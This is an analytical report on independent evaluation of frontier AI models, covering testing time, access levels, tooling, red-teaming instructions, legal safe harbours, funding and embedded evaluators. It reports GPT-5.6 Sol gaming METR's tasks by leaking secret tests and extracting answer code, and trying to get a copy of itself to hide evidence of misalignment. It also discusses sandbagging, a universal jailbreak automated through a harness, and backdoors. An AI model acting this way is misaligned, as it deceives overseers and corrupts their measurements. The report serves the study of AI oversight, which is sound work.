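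Testing can also continue after release. OpenAI's outside red teamers had access to versions of GPT-4o from early March until late June 2024, although the model came out on 13 May. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour while customers use it. It has also corrected the system card since publication, including some health results measured with the wrong settings.

How well later testing can replace earlier testing depends on whether the developer can fix a flaw before it does much damage. A developer can limit the harm from a chatbot's biased career advice by correcting it after a few weeks, but a fix comes too late if a model has already given somebody working instructions for a weapon. Ticong makes a related point about the UK institute, which can still find problems in Claude Mythos 5.1, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

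Frequent releases also make preparation harder. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi argues that capabilities are advancing much faster than Anthropic can maintain its formal testing procedures, and that models now pass tests that no longer settle what they were meant to settle. If so, evaluators need more time to build new tests just as developers have more reason to hurry them.

### How strong the evidence is

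No published study compares the findings of similar testers who had different amounts of time with the same AI system. Charnock and colleagues argue plausibly for longer windows but do not measure their effect. The table of windows does not show the effect either, because the evaluators, models and questions all differed.

Evaluators' own accounts are the best available evidence. Evaluators have an interest in asking for more time, but Apollo's account is persuasive because Apollo named the work it had not been able to do and gave up the chance to publish an assessment. The account shows that a short window can leave an important question unanswered, but not whether the extra experiments would have found anything.

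One case from April shows that a serious flaw can also turn up quickly. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, experts at the UK institute needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the model's protections against misuse for hacking. How long a flaw takes to find does not show how severe it is. OpenAI said that it fixed the problem and that other outside testers confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. For flaws like this one, reserving a few days to check the fix may be more useful than adding two weeks to the initial search.

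Time probably matters most when evaluators have to invent a new test or understand an unfamiliar kind of behaviour, and least when a known attack still works. That would explain why six hours was enough to break GPT-5.5's safeguards while Apollo could not reach a conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. But these two cases differ in almost every respect, so they are only suggestive evidence about the effect of time.

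### Measuring the effect of time directly

An experiment would have to separate the number of hours from the number of days. Organisers could take one fixed model, recruit testers of similar skill, and assign them at random to three arrangements:

- one person working for one week (40 hours)
- one person working for four weeks (160 hours)
- a team of four working for one week (160 hours between them)

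Comparing the first two would show what extra time adds, and comparing the last two would show whether giving one person longer is better than employing more people at once. The other safeguards would be the same as in a trial of pay.

Giving everyone four weeks and counting their findings after the first week could underestimate what people would find if they knew they had only a week, because people with a month may spend that week reading and building tools.

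In the model above, a single tester has about an 8% chance of finding the hard flaw in 40 hours and a 27% chance in 160. Organisers would need about 57 testers in each of the first two groups for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At $100 an hour, roughly what OpenAI paid its GPT-4 experts, those two groups alone would cost about $1.1 million. Organisers could reduce the cost by planting ten or more flaws of varying difficulty in the AI model. Each tester would then provide more information, and the organisers would know how many flaws there were to find, which they never know with an ordinary AI model.

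An experiment on whether more time produces deeper findings could use a model that is already on sale, so it wouldn't delay a release. It would have to exclude flaws that others had already published, since testers with four weeks would have more time to look those up.

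## Whether access, tools and instructions matter more than effort

More hours of testing help only if each hour offers some chance of finding the flaw. Some flaws can't be detected with the access a tester has, and better pay and longer contracts won't help until the developer provides a different kind of access. Other flaws can be detected at several levels of access. For these, deeper access only makes each hour more productive, and extra effort can sometimes make up for the lack of it.

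Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model into three bands. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings and some ability to retrain it. White-box access covers the whole model, though the developer can provide it through an interface and keep the only copy. The bands don't cover information about the model, such as internal test results.

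### From the chat window to the company's files

Anyone can test a model through its public chat window. Testers need this access to confirm flaws in the finished product, because the version a developer provides for evaluation may lack the product's filters, tools and system prompt. But the filters hide what the model could do without them, and message limits can prevent testers from collecting enough answers for reliable statistics.

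A programming interface, or API, lets testers send prompts automatically, which makes rare failures measurable. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, a tester needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and few people would do that by hand. Testers can also use an API to build an agent around the model, give it files and tools, and look for failures that appear only late in a long task.

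In both settings, a model that refuses may be unable to help or merely unwilling. To tell which, testers need a "helpful-only" version, which has had little or no training to refuse. They can then confirm that the model has a dangerous ability that people could use if they later broke its safeguards. Anthropic used such a version of Claude Opus 5.5 to measure how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. It did better than Claude Opus 5 but slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. Uuk (2026) argues in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, that regulators need to test models both with and without their safeguards.

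Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers who can read the raw text can look for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). In one evaluation, Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). But in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, which Apollo could not have learned from the answers alone. None of the comparison samples showed such signs.

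Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples the tester chooses. It can bring out harmful behaviour that prompts missed, and testers need it to confirm that a customer with fine-tuning rights could train the refusals away. Grey-box access may also include the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a harmful one-word question once in 10,000 tries. A tester who can read the probability learns this from one query, while a tester who sees only the answers would need about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one "yes".

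Testers can search for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, if they have the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) or an interface that exposes its internal state. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it by accident. Charnock and colleagues think backdoors would remain very hard to detect without access to the model's internals, even for someone with the full training data. The evidence that this access helps comes from openly available models, because as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had used it on a closed one. According to Uuk, draft European Union rules from March would let the European Commission demand the weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access a developer gives its employees.

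Finally, testers need internal documents and logs to check a developer's claims about itself. They cannot tell from prompting a model whether the developer's safety argument rests on weak evidence, or whether the model misbehaved while the developer's staff were using it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used a private version of that report and other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

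Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels, which they match to the standards in the European Union's Code of Practice.

| Level | Access to the model | Main information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | API, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw reasoning, and filters that testers can switch off | Standing instructions, topics in the training data, how well the safeguards perform | Small updates and low-risk models |
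| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds the methods behind the developer's own tests | Large gains in ability |
| AL3 | Adds the model's full internal state and full access to the filters | Adds complete internal reports, transcripts and details of the training data | Step changes in ability, or when the decision to release depends on the results |

Even AL1 gives evaluators far more than a bounty hunter gets with a public account. But the levels describe only what evaluators receive, and METR's work shows that evaluators with good access may still be unable to answer the main question.

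### What METR could not measure in GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up Codex, its software for running models as coding agents, and updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier risk report. It shared benchmark scores and reports of incidents inside the company.

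METR then began running its usual software tasks on the model to estimate its time horizon, meaning the length of task it can handle. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted source code that set out the expected answer.

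| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

All three methods have a serious drawback. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative for METR, presumably because the model had cheated on every attempt. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

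METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The estimate depended heavily on which attempts METR detected as cheating and how it counted them, and the highest figure was well outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR also thought the wording of the prompts and instructions could affect how often a model cheats.

Cheating has quickly become a bigger problem for METR's estimates. In November 2025, counting cheating as failure cut its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about a quarter. According to OpenAI, removing the successes that came from cheating cut the estimate for GPT-5.4 from roughly 13 hours to 6. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest.

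Generous access alone did not give METR a usable measurement, because METR lacked enough long tasks on which the model would have to do the work. It had a related shortage that month with Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) gave that model 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

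METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was still useful for other purposes. METR concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems at software and research, based on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend. It also learned that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, and found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour. An outsider with only an API would have had neither the scores nor the incident reports.

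### What reasoning text and internal data added

In April 2025, METR warned that its set-up for evaluating OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had limited information for interpreting the results. Uuk argues that METR could not have detected such deliberate underperformance without seeing the model's reasoning.

Four months later, METR had access to GPT-5's reasoning text. It used an AI monitor to review the text, which helped it judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The monitor also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a new "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities and monitoring results were not misleading.

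The checklist and the reasoning text support each other. If a developer has trained a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, clean reasoning is weak evidence of good behaviour. Testers can't see the training, so they have to ask the developer about it. Their conclusion then depends on whether the developer's answers are true, so a checklist is weaker evidence than documents that testers can inspect.

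Some evidence supports trusting the reasoning text itself. In separate experiments, METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use. Reading the reasoning presumably helps less when a deception is so simple that the model doesn't need to write anything down.

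METR's measurement of the later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was worse because the model's cheating had a much larger effect on the result. A lack of access does not explain the difference, since METR had raw reasoning and a completed questionnaire for that model too.

METR covered the same early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in two studies, which allows a closer comparison of access levels. For the first study, in September, METR (2026) had API access and some information from Anthropic. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

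For the second study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to a summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times the earlier rate.

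The second study also took far more work. Bot Mutiny puts METR's team at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, which would be roughly 1,100 hours. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of access from the effect of effort. But more hours with the API would not have given METR the staff numbers or the interviews, and it needed such evidence to judge what was driving the company's progress.

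### Tools, computing credits and technical help

Testers run an AI agent inside a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps. A model may complete a long task in one harness but never in a simpler one. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated computer networks when the harness condensed the record of earlier steps to the relevant parts. An outside tester who left this feature out would underestimate the model's hacking ability, and a page of documentation from the developer could prevent the mistake.

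OpenAI now gives evaluators specific guidance on getting the best performance from a model. It also asks those who measure capabilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, because many customers are likely to use the model there. This helps testers who would otherwise build everything themselves, but a tester who uses only the developer's software may miss the same problems the developer does.

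Computing credits affect the depth of testing more directly. AI companies measure usage in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI reports that when the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in its hacking tests from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top budget. An evaluator with a billion tokens could do 100 runs at the lower budget or ten at the higher one. The 100 runs would give a more precise estimate, but the model would perform worse in them than it could with more tokens. The evaluator could not solve this problem by working longer hours.

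Good tools can also show how severe a flaw is. After experts at the UK institute found their universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, they used Codex to build a harness that inserted it into each exchange and preserved it from one turn to the next. The jailbreak worked on all the forbidden hacking requests that OpenAI had provided. Someone typing into a chat window might have found the jailbreak, but would have had much more trouble showing how many requests it worked on.

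The effect of engineering help is harder to estimate. Missing files, unreliable tools and unfair scoring can all make a capable model look weak. A contact at the developer could quickly tell a tester whether an error comes from the model, the interface or the tester's own code, but no study has compared testers who had such a contact with similar testers who didn't.

Smaller organisations can at least get help from public guidance. The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a new guide by an international network of government bodies. The guide covers how to draw out a model's abilities, what to log and how to fix common technical problems. In a related paper, the French institute INESIA advises evaluators with little computing power, access or expertise to decide first which results would change somebody's next step, then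 start with light tests and go deeper only where those show a signal.

### What testers are told to do

Rewriting the instructions costs almost nothing, and one experiment has tested different versions, though with AI agents in place of human testers. Feffer and colleagues took five sets of red-teaming instructions written for people by organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute. They had an AI model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of detail about the harm, which produced 45 sets.

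One model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them with a standard automated method. Feffer and colleagues ran these against five target models, making 22,500 attacks in total, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another AI model judged whether each attack succeeded.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate | Assigned or only observed |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without | Observed |
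| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without | Observed |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long | Observed |
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high | Assigned |

If the examples caused the whole difference, an agent without them would need about 150 attacks to match the successes an agent with them got from 100. Better instructions would then have the same effect as a 50% increase in effort. But Feffer and colleagues assigned only the kind of harm and the level of detail. Whether a set of instructions contained examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals it came from, so any other difference between those originals could explain the result. They adjusted for this statistically, but five originals provide little data for that adjustment.

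The level of detail in the instructions had a small effect overall but a larger one in some cases. On one well-guarded model, GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only physical harm, and 5.3% of the time when they specified a recipe for a particular poison. Feffer and colleagues think the specific request triggered the model's refusals. Across all five models, attacks aimed at psychological harm succeeded most often with the most detailed instructions.

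In the statistical analysis by Feffer and colleagues, the kind of harm affected the odds of a successful attack nearly as much as the choice of target model. A typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change of model. An organiser who sees few successful attacks should therefore check the instructions before concluding that the model is safe.

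Feffer and colleagues found the same main patterns when they used a leading commercial model as both the attacker and the target, so the patterns are not limited to one weak attacker. It is much less clear whether they apply to people. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives an agent something to imitate, while a formal definition may trigger a refusal. A human tester might instead use a definition to recognise a subtle harm they would otherwise miss.

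The experiment also measured success rates, not the depth of the findings. If examples work because agents imitate them, they could raise the success rate while making the attacks more alike. An organiser who wants to find new kinds of flaws might give examples to half the testers and compare what the two halves find.

### Why developers limit access

Access that helps honest testers can also create security risks. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Leaked details of a filter could help other people get past it, and word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

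Even after a developer grants access, trade secrets can limit what the public learns. Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment, saying it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

Developers also need staff to set up and supervise access, and the people with the right experience may be too busy. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated contact for evaluators, accounts that expire automatically, secure reading rooms and records of who opened which file. They think such measures, many common in other industries, can probably control the risks. This is plausible for documents and most API access but less certain for weights, because nobody can recall a leaked copy, and some tools that would let testers study a model without exposing it are still slow and awkward to use.

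The security argument hardly applies to computing credits, clear documentation or a contact who answers technical questions, so a developer can offer these even to testers it doesn't know well. For more sensitive access, it can choose what to expose. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company worried about its training methods could give deeper access to the model and disclose less about how it was made. That would help a tester looking for a hidden ability, but not one who needs to check the company's safety claims.

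## Whether independence and legal protection change what is found

A tester with deep access may still avoid a subject for fear of a lawsuit, agree not to publish a criticism, or send a report that nobody at the company reads. Legal protection affects which problems testers are willing to look for. Their funding and their right to publish affect whether they can turn down a job or criticise the developer. A good reporting channel gets findings to someone who has to act on them.

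### What testers avoid when they fear a ban

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that fear of losing an account affects what researchers study as well as how much. A worried researcher might study a mild prompt attack instead of a dangerous one, or text instead of more shocking images. Many wait for somebody else to go first and then stay within the same limits. When they do find a flaw, some tell only close contacts, so others can't check the result. If this is common, the fear of a ban makes outsiders' findings less severe and less novel.

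Longpre and colleagues drew these points from informal discussions among themselves and with other testers. They acknowledge that the discussions left out people who had decided not to test, so the deterrent may be stronger than it looks. But they were also arguing for a policy change, and they did not count how many researchers had changed their plans.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that researchers have lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, Midjourney. One was an artist who had found that Midjourney's image generator copied existing work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation, and changed its terms so that it could suspend or sue people for such research. It gave no refunds, and its blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

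Suspensions would harm searches for rare failures most, because those searches need the most queries. If each query had a one-in-1,000 chance of triggering a suspension, a tester who needed about 3,000 queries to catch a one-in-1,000 failure would have only a 5% chance of finishing. A tester looking for a failure that occurs once in ten queries would need about 29 and have a 97% chance of finishing. The real risk of suspension isn't constant, and it is presumably highest for testers who push hardest on forbidden subjects.

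A company can also keep its models out of a study by not answering researchers' requests for permission. Feffer and colleagues left closed models out of their 2026 study of red-teaming instructions for this reason, although no company had threatened them. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about whether instructions matter as much for closed models.

In 2024, independent researchers mostly tested Meta's Llama models, which they could run on their own computers, and models from OpenAI, which often enforced its usage rules loosely. Other companies' models got less attention, but that doesn't mean they had fewer flaws.

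### Promises not to sue or ban

Longpre and colleagues also compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason when they enforced their rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney seemed to have an appeals process. Some companies already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to an account. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so researchers could not know beforehand whether they would be protected.

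The proposal has two parts, because a company that promises not to sue can still close an account.

| | Legal safe harbour | Technical safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| What the company promises | Not to sue researchers who follow its published rules, and to waive any terms of use that forbid their work | To make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts |
| What else it would do | Make it known that the research was in good faith if somebody else sues | Offer independent review of research proposals, a transparent appeals process, and reinstatement after a mistaken ban |
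| What it leaves out | Criminal charges | Accounts that break the published rules |

In return, researchers would test only the systems the rules cover, respect privacy, report flaws promptly and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The legal promise is written for US law. Without it, a developer might sue researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections.

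Criminals could claim to be researchers, but Longpre and colleagues argue that the legal protection depends on what a person did, which a court can check afterwards, so someone who misused a flaw would not be protected. The technical promise is harder to keep because the company has to judge an account while suspicious queries are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and nonprofits vouch for their own researchers, giving those researchers access keys that the company can trace, and making the institutions responsible for any misuse. This could work well for academics, but less well for an artist with no institution. A company could also choose only friendly institutions as partners.

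No company can protect a tester from criminal law. Producing certain images is illegal in some countries whatever the purpose, so governments may need to act before testers can safely check whether a model produces them. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not clearly cover research on topics such as hate speech.

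OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and widened its safe harbour to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the scope remained unclear. Adoption of the proposal since then seems to have been piecemeal. OpenAI's public safety bounty now rewards some flaws outside traditional security, but only in listed categories or case by case. Most of the reporting systems compared in *FLARE-AI* allow public disclosure. This helps testers after they have found a flaw, but it doesn't protect the accounts they need to look for one.

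OpenAI's change could have provided good evidence on whether legal protection affects what people look for. Researchers could compare independent studies of OpenAI's models from before and after the change, and check whether the studies shifted towards riskier subjects more than studies of other companies' models did. Without such a comparison, the case that safe harbours lead to deeper findings relies on testers' own accounts and a plausible explanation of why they would.

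### Getting a finding to someone who can act

In 2025, Longpre and Appel presented a broader proposal, based on a paper with 34 authors, that includes a standard AI flaw report. The report records the system, the time, what happened, how to reproduce it, which policy it violates, and tags that help the developer set priorities. For a harmful output, the tester would also state how often it appears in response to relevant prompts. These details would make findings easier to reproduce and rank, whoever discovered them.

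Longpre and Appel distinguish evaluators contracted by the developer, who normally have someone to contact, from researchers without a contract. Many companies give these researchers only an email address, which Longpre and Appel consider inadequate because it doesn't let a tester stay anonymous while helping the company reproduce and fix a flaw.

A flaw in one model often exists in others, so the proposed coordination centre would send each report to everyone who might need to act, including the model's developer, companies that have built products on it, hosting services and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw later, after a delay set by the centre. Sending a report to more recipients makes a leak more likely, and a leak could help attackers before every company has a fix.

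How long to wait before publishing a flaw depends on what kind it is. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, treats a flaw as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to cause concrete harm, and a specific fix is feasible. Transluce warns the developer of such flaws before publishing them. It classes most of the problems it studies separately, as behavioural flaws, such as behaviour that harms users' wellbeing. Delay is harder to justify for many of these, since attackers would gain little from learning about them and users might want to know.

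By publishing this policy, Transluce meets one of the conditions in AEF-1. That standard, titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, requires evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find. Both the requirement and SecureBio's promise to explain how a short testing window affected its judgement bind the evaluator, and neither can make a developer fix anything.

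In its September principles for outside assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix the problems they find before they publish, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay is reasonable for a universal jailbreak. But a company could also use the time to prepare its public response to a finding that has no quick fix.

Published criticism can lead to changes even when the reviewer has no formal power to require them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 automated AI research, and judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review in anticipation of changes to the report, which it expected the public version to include. It published both versions of the review and explained how they differed.

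### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees risks losing income if it criticises the developer or refuses a badly designed job. METR avoids this by relying on donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), several foundations and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

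METR refuses fees but accepts access to models and what it calls "significant free tokens", which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It would have to pay to replace the tokens, and it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model. Refusing fees makes METR more independent, but a company could still weaken its work considerably by withdrawing cooperation.

Anthropic has also chosen an evaluator that it pays. In September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to red team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the partnership. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc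 (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thought pooled or government funding would be better.

A large consulting firm such as Accenture may depend less on any one AI developer than a small evaluator would. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so even with pooled funding it would have a commercial interest in their trusting the technology.

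Government funding also doesn't guarantee access to models. The UK institute doesn't need a developer's fees, but Anthropic was still able to refuse it access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Without a legal right of access, a public body depends on the developer's permission, much as a charity does.

There is no good comparison of what evaluators find under different funding models. Longpre and colleagues point to well-known conflicts of interest in other kinds of auditing when a company picks its own auditor. On that reasoning, who chooses the evaluator matters as well as who pays, and a pooled fund would help less if each developer could still choose the evaluator it found easiest to deal with.

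### Who can block a conclusion

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR understood informally that the teams were checking for confidential information, not approving its views on risk. It did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review. But it warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore asked readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

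Anthropic had broader power over a METR review in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had begun the work before Anthropic announced new terms for METR, and expected those terms to govern later projects.

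METR has also commented on information withheld from published reports. Sato, a METR staff member, said that METR's account of GPT-5 had omitted details of OpenAI's assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, but that none of this affected the conclusions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and assessed Anthropic's redactions on four criteria, including their scope and the reasons Anthropic gave for them. In its February to March risk report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions.

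These disclosures are a good reason to trust METR's published reviews. They are weaker evidence that a veto does no harm, because readers would probably never hear of a review that a developer blocked. An evaluator might also avoid a sensitive subject in advance. Some contracted red teamers told Singh and colleagues that they had done this to remain free to write about the subject later.

One recent case shows the value of combining private access with a right to comment. Anthropic wrote in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two"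 would have been more informative than "less than two". METR needed the private version to make this correction and the right to publish to share it.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors some banking regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise that month.

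Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. Anthropic wants evaluators to know as much about its systems as it does, so that they can draw public conclusions from evidence it considers too sensitive to publish. Its conditions for independence include that evaluators hold no equity in Anthropic. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

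OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers four organisations: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Apollo Research gives more detail about its own arrangement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), as does Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Size and scope | Publication |
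|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, company equipment and a workspace | Six people, with broad access similar to an employee's | METR publishes its conclusions. Anthropic can't veto them but can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved employees | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert human control | Two reports, with possible redactions of confidential evidence |
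| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR can publish, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal tests of alignment, on site | Six weeks, studying how well those tests capture behaviour such as deception | Findings for both OpenAI and the public |
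| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |

These arrangements provide far more time than most pre-release windows. If all six members of Apollo's team work full time, they will have roughly 4,000 hours between them. They can also study a model during training, when OpenAI may still be able to change the training process.

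The companies' arrangements differ mainly in breadth. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR's team has access comparable to an employee's and can publish without a veto. OpenAI assigns each organisation a narrower question. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within its chosen training run, but it isn't free to follow a worrying lead into every part of the company.

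In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. She thought interviews were important because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that the industry has no standards for this work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

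*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which include unusually detailed rules on using what employees say. Apollo can publish information from employee discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee said that a monitoring system had failed for a week, and the logs Apollo could see did not cover that week, OpenAI could keep the failure out of Apollo's report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then state that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, so readers would know that information was missing but not what it was.

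OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Anthropic's terms also permit redactions. When METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research pace in November, Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers of assessments of either company may therefore get a reliable conclusion but little of the evidence needed to check it.

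Goodfire's role is less like an audit, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own staff. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Such work could still improve OpenAI's models a great deal, but that is different from telling the public whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

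### Whether closeness is worse than ignorance

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accounting rules would probably force METR to withdraw from an audit of Anthropic, that METR has too few staff for the task, and that its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows it.

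Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms. The lack of a veto answers part of the criticism, because METR can publish an unwelcome conclusion, but Anthropic doesn't have to keep giving METR inside access afterwards. Friendships are also harder to regulate than financial ties. OpenAI's rules include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, presumably to discourage evaluators from using an assessment to seek a job, but such rules can't stop evaluators from giving the benefit of the doubt to people they like.

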